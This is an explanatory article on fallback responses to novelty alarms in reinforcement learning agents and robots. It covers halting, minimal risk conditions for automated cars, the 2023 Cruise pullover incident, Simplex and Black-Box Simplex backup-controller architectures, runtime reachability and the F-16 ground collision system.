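# Fallback responses to detected novelty in reinforcement learning agents

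## The alarm, the fallback and the two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a reward (a number that rates the outcome), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Developers usually freeze the policy when training ends. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it from a backgammon program of the 1990s to controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. After deployment, a frozen policy encounters situations that its training never covered, where it can behave poorly or dangerously.

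A common precaution is to run the policy alongside a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when a measure of unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm instead of following the policy, such as stopping, running a simpler controller or calling a person. There is a large literature on detection but a smaller one on how to get from an alarm to a response. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) described certifiably joining monitors to fallbacks in complex systems as "a broadly understudied problem".

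### One robot, step by step

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels through an office building, and its developers trained it in dry corridors. Ten times a second, it reads its camera and wheel sensors, its policy picks a speed and a steering angle, and it moves. Each cycle is a step, and the steps from pickup to delivery make up an episode. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the robot, it depends on the robot's mass, its motors and the grip of its wheels. The nominal policy is the policy that controls the robot while no alarm is active.

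The robot enters a wet corridor at 1.5 metres per second, steers around a bin, and slides 4 centimetres wide of where the same command would have put it on a dry floor. (All the robot's figures here are invented.) A monitor can detect this with a novelty score, a number computed at each step that should rise as the situation becomes less familiar. One common method trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the gap between prediction and outcome as the score. If the gap stays under 1 centimetre on dry floors and the threshold is 2 centimetres, the slide sets off the alarm.

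Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a pair of neural networks. They freeze one with random weights and train the other to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. On unfamiliar data the outputs differ more, and the size of the difference is the novelty score. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that this matches or beats detectors that need about 600 times as much computation.

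A monitor can also accumulate evidence. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a running sum

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the score at step t and Ā is its average on held-out training data. When the sum exceeds its threshold, the system halts. Suppose the robot's forecasts miss by 0.5 centimetres on average in dry corridors and by 1 centimetre on a merely damp floor. No single step comes near the 2-centimetre threshold, but the running sum grows by 0.5 a step and passes a threshold of 5 at the eleventh. The price is a delay of just over a second.

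### Novelty, uncertainty, failure and danger

A novelty alarm is evidence that something is unfamiliar. Engineers want it to warn them that the policy will fail or that somebody will get hurt, but unfamiliarity does not necessarily lead to either.

Novelty is a relation between the present situation and the training data. If painters turn the corridor's white walls green overnight, every camera image differs from every training image and the novelty score rises, but a policy that steers by the edge of the floor drives exactly as before. It can also be unclear whether a situation is novel. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs by a factor of two. Their classifier still got 80.4% of them right, against 93.7% of the originals, and they saw no principled way to decide whether the brightened set counted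 as out of distribution. The answer also depends on what the situation is compared with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the training data from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A wet floor is novel against the robot's training data but well inside its domain, because office floors get mopped.

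Uncertainty is a property of the policy, and it can be high even in a familiar situation. When a familiar pillar stands in the middle of the lobby and the robot can pass it equally well on either side, the policy splits its probability evenly between left and right, although nothing is new or wrong. Römer and colleagues likewise allow for uncertainty to rise temporarily in successful runs by robots that learn from human demonstrations. Novelty can also occur without uncertainty, which is more worrying. Water on grey linoleum barely changes the camera image, so the policy may put nearly all its probability on the usual speed.

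Failure means that the policy does not accomplish its task. The robot can drive down a familiar corridor and, without hesitating or causing harm, leave the parcel at the wrong door. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a robot arm confidently places an object in the wrong location. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that small action errors can also add up over a long task until the policy fails well within its training distribution.

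A flawless novelty detector can still miss some of a classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector for image classifiers by giving it the correct labels for "familiar" and "novel". In the easiest group of tests, the novel images showed classes of object that the classifier had never learned, so all its answers on them were wrong and the detector caught every one. In most of these tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier made those errors on familiar images. It missed more in tests with blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images.

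Danger depends on the consequences of a mistake. Where the robot's corridor crosses a forklift lane, the situation is familiar, the policy's confidence in its action is high and the crossing nearly always succeeds, but one mistake could injure somebody. Sinha and colleagues draw the same contrast for a delivery drone: failing to detect an unfamiliar species of bird far away matters much less than failing to detect a nearby tree. A novelty score doesn't measure the stakes, so a designer who wants to account for them has to do so separately, through the threshold or the choice of fallback.

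### Novel observations and novel dynamics

Nasvytis and colleagues classify novelty in reinforcement learning by which part of the decision process changes. They call a change a sensory anomaly if it alters the agent's observations but not the transition function, as a green wall or a smudged lens does. They call it a semantic anomaly if it alters the transition function itself, as a wet floor does. Plainer names for these are observation novelty and dynamics novelty.

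A fallback can work under one kind of novelty and fail under the other. Suppose the robot's fallback is an emergency stop, and its engineers measured a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared on dry linoleum. From speed v with deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/2a, which at 1.5 metres per second comes to 0.56 metres. The green wall does not change this distance. The wet floor, however, both sets off the alarm and weakens the braking. If the deceleration falls to 0.5 metres per second squared, the same stop takes 2.25 metres. A backup controller that follows the corridor with the nominal policy's own camera has the opposite weakness. A smudge on the lens disables both controllers, but on a wet floor with a clean lens the backup still has good information about where the robot is.

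Monitors also detect some kinds of novelty better than others. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built early benchmarks for changed dynamics because learned controllers often overfit to their training environment. But *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes that detectors of changed transitions cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of trouble. Detectors that forecast one step ahead also miss some changes in the dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues tested the best such detector of the time on noise whose size stayed constant but whose values began to depend on earlier ones, as a fault in a joint or a lens might produce. The chance that the detector scored an abnormal step higher than a normal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing, averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57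 when it affected the dynamics.

The designer can therefore seldom tell from the alarm alone which kind of novelty has occurred, and needs either a fallback that works for both kinds or extra sensors to distinguish them.

### False alarms and missed detections

The simplest way to count a monitor's errors is input by input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A false alarm is then an image that the monitor rejects although the network was right about it, and a missed detection is an image that the monitor accepts although the network was wrong. In simulated heavy fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of the images. A novelty monitor based on simple properties such as brightness had missed detections on only 1.2% of all images.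 But it also had false alarms on 66.6% of all images, nearly all of the 70.7% that the network had read correctly, and it accepted only about one image in twenty. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate tolerable because such images are rare in practice.

When an agent acts over many steps, a false alarm rate that seems negligible per step can still lead to interruptions on a large share of trips. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary steps, and a delivery takes 200 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a delivery would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real figure would usually be lower, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and false alarms tend to come in clusters.

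Errors are better counted per episode. A false alarm is an alarm in an episode that the nominal policy would have completed safely. A missed detection is a failure of the nominal policy with no alarm in time to act. False alarms are hard to identify once the fallback takes over, because nobody sees how the nominal policy would have fared. Researchers avoid this problem by letting the policy run to the end and applying the monitor to the recordings. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does this. It counts any threshold crossing during a successful run as a false alarm, and it counts a failed run as detected if the score crosses the threshold at or after the moment the failure began.

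Ahmed and colleagues, working with robot arms, define that moment as whichever comes first, the last step at which the robot drops the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the first stage of the task that the failed run never reaches. Neither rule depends on whether an alarm left time to respond. An alarm two seconds after the robot's wheels leave the top stair would count as a detection in the recordings, but for the fallback it is a miss because it comes too late. The surgical study excludes alarms before the onset from its detection rate and reports them separately, although a fallback could make the best use of them.

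Römer and colleagues give more credit for earlier warnings. A correctly predicted failure earns 1 minus the fraction of the maximum episode length that has passed, so a warning at 30% earns 0.7. Their results also show a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. They combined two signals, unfamiliar observations and disorder in the policy's proposed actions. When the alarm required both, it caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successful episodes undisturbed. When either was enough, it caught every failure but left only 5% of successful episodes undisturbed. The choice between such settings depends on the consequences of each error, which depend on the fallback.

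### What a system can do after the alarm

A classifier that rejects an image can simply return no answer. A robot, as Sinha and colleagues stress, must always choose some action, and even standing still is one. The main responses are these:

- Halting: the robot brakes and stays where it is.
- Switching to a backup controller: a simpler controller, which engineers have verified in advance or check as it runs, takes over from the nominal policy.
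- Recovering: the system picks a manoeuvre that suits the situation, such as reversing into the dry corridor, and so brings the robot to a place where it can safely remain.
- Slowing down: the robot carries on with its task at a lower speed or with wider margins.
- Handing over: a human or a more capable agent takes control.

Each fallback response can add a hazard. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone whose detector has become unreliable should perhaps land, but with limited sensing it may land on a busy road.

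A safety filter, unlike a fallback, works at every step, whether or not there has been an alarm. It checks the policy's proposed action against a model of the dynamics and corrects it if it would lead somewhere unsafe. Near a wall, it might cut the robot's speed from 1.5 to 1.2 metres per second, but the policy stays in charge. A fallback does nothing until the alarm, then replaces or restricts the policy until control returns. Sinha and colleagues describe existing filters as working in settings where the dynamics and the state are known. The wet floor is not such a setting. A filter with a dry-floor model would compute a stopping distance of 0.56 metres and allow a speed at which the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop.

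### Why acting differs from classifying

Rejecting one photograph has no effect on the next, but in a control loop the response changes what the agent observes afterwards. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company, where matching a driver to a rider moves the driver and so changes which matches are available later. For the robot, the fallback itself can produce novelty. If the nominal policy trained only at normal speed, driving slowly along the corridor generates wheel readings and image sequences that were not in its training. The slow driving can keep the score high even after the floor is dry. Returning control to the nominal policy therefore requires separating the effect of the slow driving from the original cause.

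The monitors also differ in how quickly they raise the alarm. If the robot enters the wet patch 3 metres from a staircase and needs 2.25 metres to stop, the alarm has to come within 0.75 metres, which is five steps at this speed. Which monitor is faster depends on the change. Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to the agent's actions in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. With severe noise, the one-step forecaster, fitted with a running sum, took 1.7 steps on average to raise the alarm, while their own detector, which looks for patterns over a window of ten steps, took 69.4. With mild noise, the forecaster took 76.3 steps and their detector took 42.1. In 42 steps the delivery robot would travel more than 6 metres, past the edge of the stairs.

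Some failures leave more time for detection than others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* distinguishes erratic behaviour from stalled progress. A monitor must catch erratic behaviour as fast as possible, because the robot may knock things over or end up somewhere hard to recover from, but it can establish that progress has stalled only by observing for longer. For the robot on the wet floor, a braking command at the sixth step is too late, even if the alarm that triggers it is accurate.

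## Halting and what makes a stopped state safe

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. The argument for it has four premises: the alarm means the nominal policy is unreliable; stopping takes no skill, so a system can do it even when its policy is failing; the stopped state stays safe; and stopping harms nobody else. All four usually hold for a delivery robot in a dry corridor, but they are harder to defend for a robot arm holding a load, a flying drone, a car in a motorway lane, or an insulin pump.

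Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, reviewed earlier systems that trigger a fallback when a novelty score crosses a threshold. They found some fallbacks that suited only one domain and others that the designers had "naively assumed to always be safe".

### From an alarm to a reason to stop

Novelty does not always lead to failure, so a policy can still be more likely to succeed than to fail after an alarm. Suppose the policy would fail in 1 episode in 100, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those episodes and in 10% of the rest. Over 10,000 episodes, that gives 90 alarms in episodes that would fail and 990 in episodes that would succeed, so the policy would have completed 11 of every 12 episodes with an alarm.

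Even if an agent makes twelve needless stops for every failure it prevents, stopping can be right if a needless stop does less than a twelfth of the harm of a failure. A robot arm that pauses over its bench loses a minute of work, but one that carries on might crush somebody's hand. A delivery drone that lands needlessly misses a delivery and perhaps puts people below at some risk. A self-driving car that stops needlessly on a motorway exposes its passengers to the traffic behind them. An insulin pump that stops whenever its wearer eats an unusual meal withholds insulin just when the wearer needs more of it.

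### What stopping takes

The word "stop" covers several actions, which differ in how much skill they need:

- Pausing: the system holds its present state with sensors and motors running, ready to carry on. The arm keeps its load in the air. The drone hovers, which requires a good estimate of its own position.
- Powering off: the system cuts the energy to its motors. Many industrial arms have brakes that lock when the current fails, so they keep their pose. An arm without such brakes sags, and a suction gripper drops its load when the vacuum fails. A drone falls out of the air.
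- Aborting: the system gives up the task and leaves things as they are. The arm may still have a load in its gripper, and somebody has to decide what to do with it.
- Resetting: the system and its surroundings go back to a starting condition. A simulator does this instantly. In a workshop, a person has to put the parts back and the arm has to travel to its home position, a movement that can itself cause a collision.
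- Moving to a safe place before stopping: the arm lowers its load to the bench, the drone flies to an empty field, and the car drives to the hard shoulder.

Powering off is the only option that takes no skill, but it is the worst one for the drone. The alarm means that some of the abilities the other options need may be unreliable. If the drone's policy has become unreliable because it can no longer identify the ground from camera images, the drone cannot use those images to choose a field to land in.

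Some machines cannot stop in the middle of their task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which the student pilot of an F-16 passed out during a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Cutting the engine would not have prevented a crash. The safe response was a manoeuvre that engineers had designed for this one danger, and it relied on data about the ground's location.

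### How long a stopped state stays safe

Hobbs and colleagues separate two sets of states that people easily confuse. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this instant. The safe set, C_S, lies within it and contains only states from which the system never breaks a rule later:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

Their example is a car approaching a wall, which is in the constraint set until it hits the wall. At 100 miles per hour and two feet away, it is still in the constraint set but no longer in the safe set. By the stopping-distance formula, it would have to brake at about 1,600 metres per second squared, roughly 170 times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres manage about one times gravity, so an alarm at that moment comes too late for the car to stop before the wall.

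Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safe set is defined for a system together with its controller, so nobody can call a stopped state safe without specifying what the controller does next. An arm holding a load over a bench is in a safe set if its brakes have locked, but not if the brakes are released and the motors are off.

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor at zero altitude and zero speed whose recovery policy is to do nothing. It will stay there, but that does not make it safe if it has landed on a road. A hovering quadrotor is safe only until its battery runs low.

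In practice, halting is often a sound response if the stopped state stays safe for longer than help takes to arrive. A drone that can hover for ten minutes can wait for an operator who responds within two, but it has to land if the operator needs half an hour.

An insulin pump shows that a stopped state may be safe only for a limited time. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and need a steady supply. When blood sugar is low or falling fast, stopping the pump is the right response, and some pumps do it automatically. At other times, the wearer can tolerate a short interruption, but the insulin already in the body wears off within hours, and an interruption that lasts overnight can cause a life-threatening illness. If the pump stops and sounds an alarm while the wearer is asleep, stopping is safe only if the alarm wakes someone in time to restore the supply.

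### Who else a stop affects

A stop can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the machine. Suppose a car halts in a motorway lane in fog, and a driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, they cover 45 metres before braking. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, they hit the stationary car at about 22 metres per second, or 79 kilometres per hour. This can happen even if the automated car braked perfectly and was right to stop relying on its policy.

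Stopping at low speed can also cause harm, as when stationary driverless taxis blocked junctions during a blackout in San Francisco. A paused arm may look switched off to a worker, who then reaches under the load. Unlike the taxis and the arm, the pump puts only its wearer at risk.

### The minimal risk condition

Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stop that takes its surroundings into account. The term appears in J3016, the document in which the engineering standards body SAE defines the levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reproduces the definition as it then stood: a condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. That wording does not require a stop. *Minimal risk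 condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, requires a "stable, stopped condition" and lists reasons for ending a trip, such as a breakdown or a departure from the operational design domain.

The definitions aim to reduce risk, so where the car stops matters as much as whether it stops. A 2024 international standard, summarised by iTeh Standards (2024), divides the manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It includes principles for choosing between them based on the vehicle's state and the traffic. The standard does not cover the detection methods that trigger the manoeuvre, so a developer has to design the link from a novelty alarm to the manoeuvre separately.

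There is also a dispute about which stopping place counts as safe. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can attain, given the limits of its automated driving system, from the condition it should attain, given only the rest of the vehicle and the road. If the sensors on the car's right side fail next to an empty hard shoulder, the attainable condition may be a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The Center reads J3016 as using the attainable condition, which sets a lower standard for a developer whose system copes badly with failed sensors. The expected condition removes that advantage, but the car may be unable to meet it at the moment of the alarm unless the developer has prepared in advance, for instance by adding a second set of sensors.

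The United Nations rules use a slightly different term, "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vendor, a car that relies on a human to take over must move to this condition if that person does not respond. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June. One of the two instruments, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is still a draft. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months.

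The requirements specify when the car must reach the end state, but not how or where. In the proposed guidance summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the end state is a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft text neither required manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe location nor defined such a location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If the final text has the same gap, the reports will include a car that fails to stop but may omit one that stops just past a blind bend.

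### A pullover after a collision

A car that chooses where to stop has to move to get there, and in October 2023 that movement injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A hit-and-run driver had struck the pedestrian and thrown them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), the Cruise car braked but could not avoid the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping a second time.

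Cruise explained the second movement in a recall it filed on 7 November with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It stated that after some collisions its Collision Detection Subsystem could make the car "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary" when a pullover was the wrong response.

A collision detector triggered this fallback, so the case doesn't show how well novelty detection works, but it does show what can go wrong after a correct alarm. The system correctly detected a collision but misdiagnosed what kind it was. It chose a response that suits, for example, a scrape between two cars, after which clearing the lane protects everyone. A novelty alarm gives a fallback even less information about what has happened.

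A cruder fallback, staying put after any collision, would have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian. A draft of the UN rules had a nearly identical requirement, that the car remain stationary unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US car manufacturers, objected that this seemed to assume such agents would be nearby immediately after a crash. The objection is strong on fast roads, where a car that stays in its lane may wait a long time in the path of traffic.

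Whether the car should move depends on the chance that somebody is under or beside it. Suppose that moving with a person underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting in a quiet street is expected to cause. Then the car should move only if the chance of a person being there is below 1 in 1,000, which is hard to establish without sensors that cover the space beneath the car. Waiting is more dangerous on a motorway, and if the ratio falls to 20 there, a chance below 1 in 20 justifies moving.

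Cruise suspended its driverless operations and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reporting. NHTSA found that two of the company's reports had left out the details of what happened after the impact, the only part of the record that concerned the fallback. An engineer who read only the account of the impact would have learned that the car braked for a pedestrian and could not stop in time.

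### When to halt by default

Halting is a good default for a machine that can stop from any state it normally reaches, using equipment that the novelty has not impaired. The stopped state must also remain safe for longer than help takes to arrive, and the machine must stop where it does not endanger others. After stopping, the machine should not move until a person or a reliable sensor has established what happened.

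An arm with locking brakes over a fenced bench meets all these conditions. The delivery robot meets them in most corridors but not in the forklift lane, where it should keep moving until it is across. The drone meets them only on the ground, away from roads and people. The motorway car should stop in its lane only when it cannot reach the shoulder safely.

Stopping an insulin pump is safe while blood sugar is low or falling, and at other times only for as long as the wearer can go without insulin. For a longer interruption, a better fallback is to switch from the learned policy to a much simpler controller that delivers insulin at a fixed rate a clinician chose in advance.

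## Switching to a verified backup controller

A backup controller performs worse than the learned policy, but engineers can establish what it will do. Similarly, a fixed insulin rate ignores most of what the wearer does, but a clinician can work out its effects in advance. Engineers usually combine a learned policy and a backup controller using the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system was running.

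### Three components

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. A much faster program may be too complicated to verify, but the system can still run it inside a verified layer that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or alter them. The layer checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The answer is always correct, and it comes quickly whenever the fast program works.

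A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

The architecture has three components:

- The nominal policy, which the literature calls the advanced or high-performance controller. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
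- The backup controller, also called the baseline, safety or high-assurance controller. Engineers prove that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
- The decision module. At each control step, it predicts what would happen if the nominal policy stayed in charge, and gives control to the backup controller if the prediction is bad enough. Engineers have to verify this too.

Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the states in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

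The safety proof covers only the backup controller, the decision module and the model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can therefore retrain the nominal policy without repeating the proof. They add that the arrangement should increase confidence in a system, but that developers still need some confidence in the nominal policy.

### The switching rule

The recoverable region, R, is the set of states from which the backup controller could take over immediately and keep the system safe from then on. It is a safe set, as described in the previous section, for the system running under the backup controller.

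The decision module must act before the system leaves R, because afterwards the backup controller can no longer guarantee anything. If the module makes a decision every s seconds and the system is in R now, the nominal policy can keep control for another s seconds on two conditions, which Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out:

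1. Every state that the system could reach within s seconds is safe.
2. Every state that the system could be in after exactly s seconds lies in R.

If both conditions hold, the system will still be in R at the next decision, and the module can repeat the check. If either fails, the backup controller takes over immediately, while the system is still in R. By induction, the system stays safe whatever the nominal policy does. Checking only the final state would let a robot hit a door frame on its way to somewhere safe, and checking only the states along the way would let it avoid every collision for s seconds but end up moving too fast to stop before a wall.

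The delivery robot gives a simple case. Its backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so with the robot at distance d from the top of a staircase and speed v, the recoverable region is

R = {(d, v) : v²/4 ≤ d}.

The module decides whether to switch every 0.1 seconds, and the nominal policy can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second, the robot could reach 1.6 metres per second and cover 0.155 metres by the next decision. It would then need 0.64 metres to stop, so the module must switch if the staircase is less than 0.795 metres away. Braking immediately takes 0.56 metres, and the other 0.23 metres allow for the effects of one more step under the nominal policy. If the module has access to the proposed command and that command is to hold a steady 1.5 metres per second, the threshold falls to about 0.71 metres.

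The state can include more than position and speed. Phan and colleagues consider a small rover that must never run out of power. Its backup plan is to return to the last charging station. The return trip takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving the station, as long as a backup navigation controller does the steering. The rover turns back when its battery falls to the level that this trip needs. The advanced navigation controller does not guarantee that the rover stays within this energy limit, so the mission planner and the navigation have to switch to their backups together. If only the planner switches, the rover could take a route to the charger that uses too much energy.

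In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to a delivery robot trained by reinforcement learning to follow a path. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of the path on a pavement about 2 metres wide. The backup controller steered towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

To map the recoverable region, Jäger and colleagues simulated the backup controller from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. From the starting states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. Because the robot could move 0.05 metres in one control period, they reduced the limit to 0.631 metres and had the decision module switch to the backup controller when the robot exceeded it.

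They then tested the system in simulation on a square track with sharp turns. A policy whose training they had deliberately cut short strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path by itself and up to 0.936 metres with the Simplex architecture. The fully trained policy strayed up to 1.375 metres by itself and up to 0.708 metres with the architecture. However, the architecture reduced the fully trained policy's average speed from 0.730 to 0.492 metres per second, almost the same as the backup controller's 0.490 when used alone. On a gently curving track, the architecture hardly changed the average speed.

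### Black-Box Simplex

A formula gives the recoverable region of a braking robot, but for many systems nobody can work the region out in advance. If the dynamics are nonlinear, there is no direct way to construct a backup controller and prove it safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. The backup controller can be a neural network or have bugs, because the decision module checks each of the controller's plans before using it.

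At each step:

1. The nominal policy proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the policy's proposal and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it in place of the previous plan. Otherwise, it keeps the previous plan.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the plan.

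A plan is permanently safe if the system stays safe during the plan and then forever while repeating the last command. For a car, the plan could be to drive to the side of the road and stop. For the delivery robot, it could be to take one more step at the policy's chosen speed and then brake.

The system provably always has a safe plan for its current state. It starts with a permanently safe plan, and the module only ever replaces that plan with another permanently safe one. What remains of such a plan after its first command is also permanently safe. If the nominal policy, the backup controller or the check takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan.

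This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan and never let the nominal policy act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The nominal policy keeps full control if each of its commands leads to a state from which some safe plan exists, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. With a worse backup controller, the system stays safe but the nominal policy has control less often.

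Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers used numerical optimisation, which the researchers could cut short to make the commands unsafe. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller proposed a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the previous plan kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

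The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighter aircraft. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. The original system was mainly for encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, less than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart.

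With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and interfered less with the direct routes that the nominal controller had chosen. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe again. Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

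These results strongly support the logic of the architecture. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the F-16 simulation that checked the plans had the same dynamics as the simulated flight. A real aircraft would deviate from the simulation, and it would not take much deviation to erase a half-foot margin over the required separation. However, the required separation is three times the near-collision distance, which leaves room for some error before anyone is in danger.

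The checks also take computing time. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. Simulating 60 seconds of flight for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers made a decision every 2 seconds. The aircraft would stay safe on the stored plan in the meantime, but the nominal controller would lose most of its influence.

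### Reachability while the system runs

A single simulation checks one possible trajectory. If the measurements are noisy or the surface is uneven, the module has to check every trajectory that could result. Reachability analysis does this by computing a set that contains every state the system could reach.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used real-time reachability to supervise a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their learned controller was trained by imitation, but the method works equally well with a reinforcement learning policy because it uses only the controller's output. In each control period, the program assumes that the car will hold the current steering command and covers the car's possible positions over a short time horizon with a chain of boxes. If any box touches an obstacle, a wall or the predicted position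 of another car, a safety controller takes over.

The boxes are always larger than the true set, so they miss no possible collision. This causes needless switches when a box touches a cone that the car would have avoided. If time is left in the control period, the program repeats the calculation with steps half as long, which gives smaller boxes and fewer needless switches.

The check may allow a steering command that causes no collision within the horizon but leaves the car in a state from which the safety controller cannot avoid one afterwards. The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the safety controller to act. The forecast for other cars also assumes that they will keep their speed and direction, which a racing opponent may not do.

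### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, is a switching system whose nominal controller is a person. It predicts an imminent collision with the ground by combining a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

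The requirements for Auto GCAS limit how early it can take over. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* likewise places "Do Not Interfere" above avoiding ground collisions, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them and a needless pull-up could distract or disorient them.

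This ranking can save more lives if it keeps pilots from switching the system off. A version that could prevent every crash would prevent only 50% of them if half the pilots had switched it off. A version that misses one crash in ten would prevent 90% if every pilot left it on.

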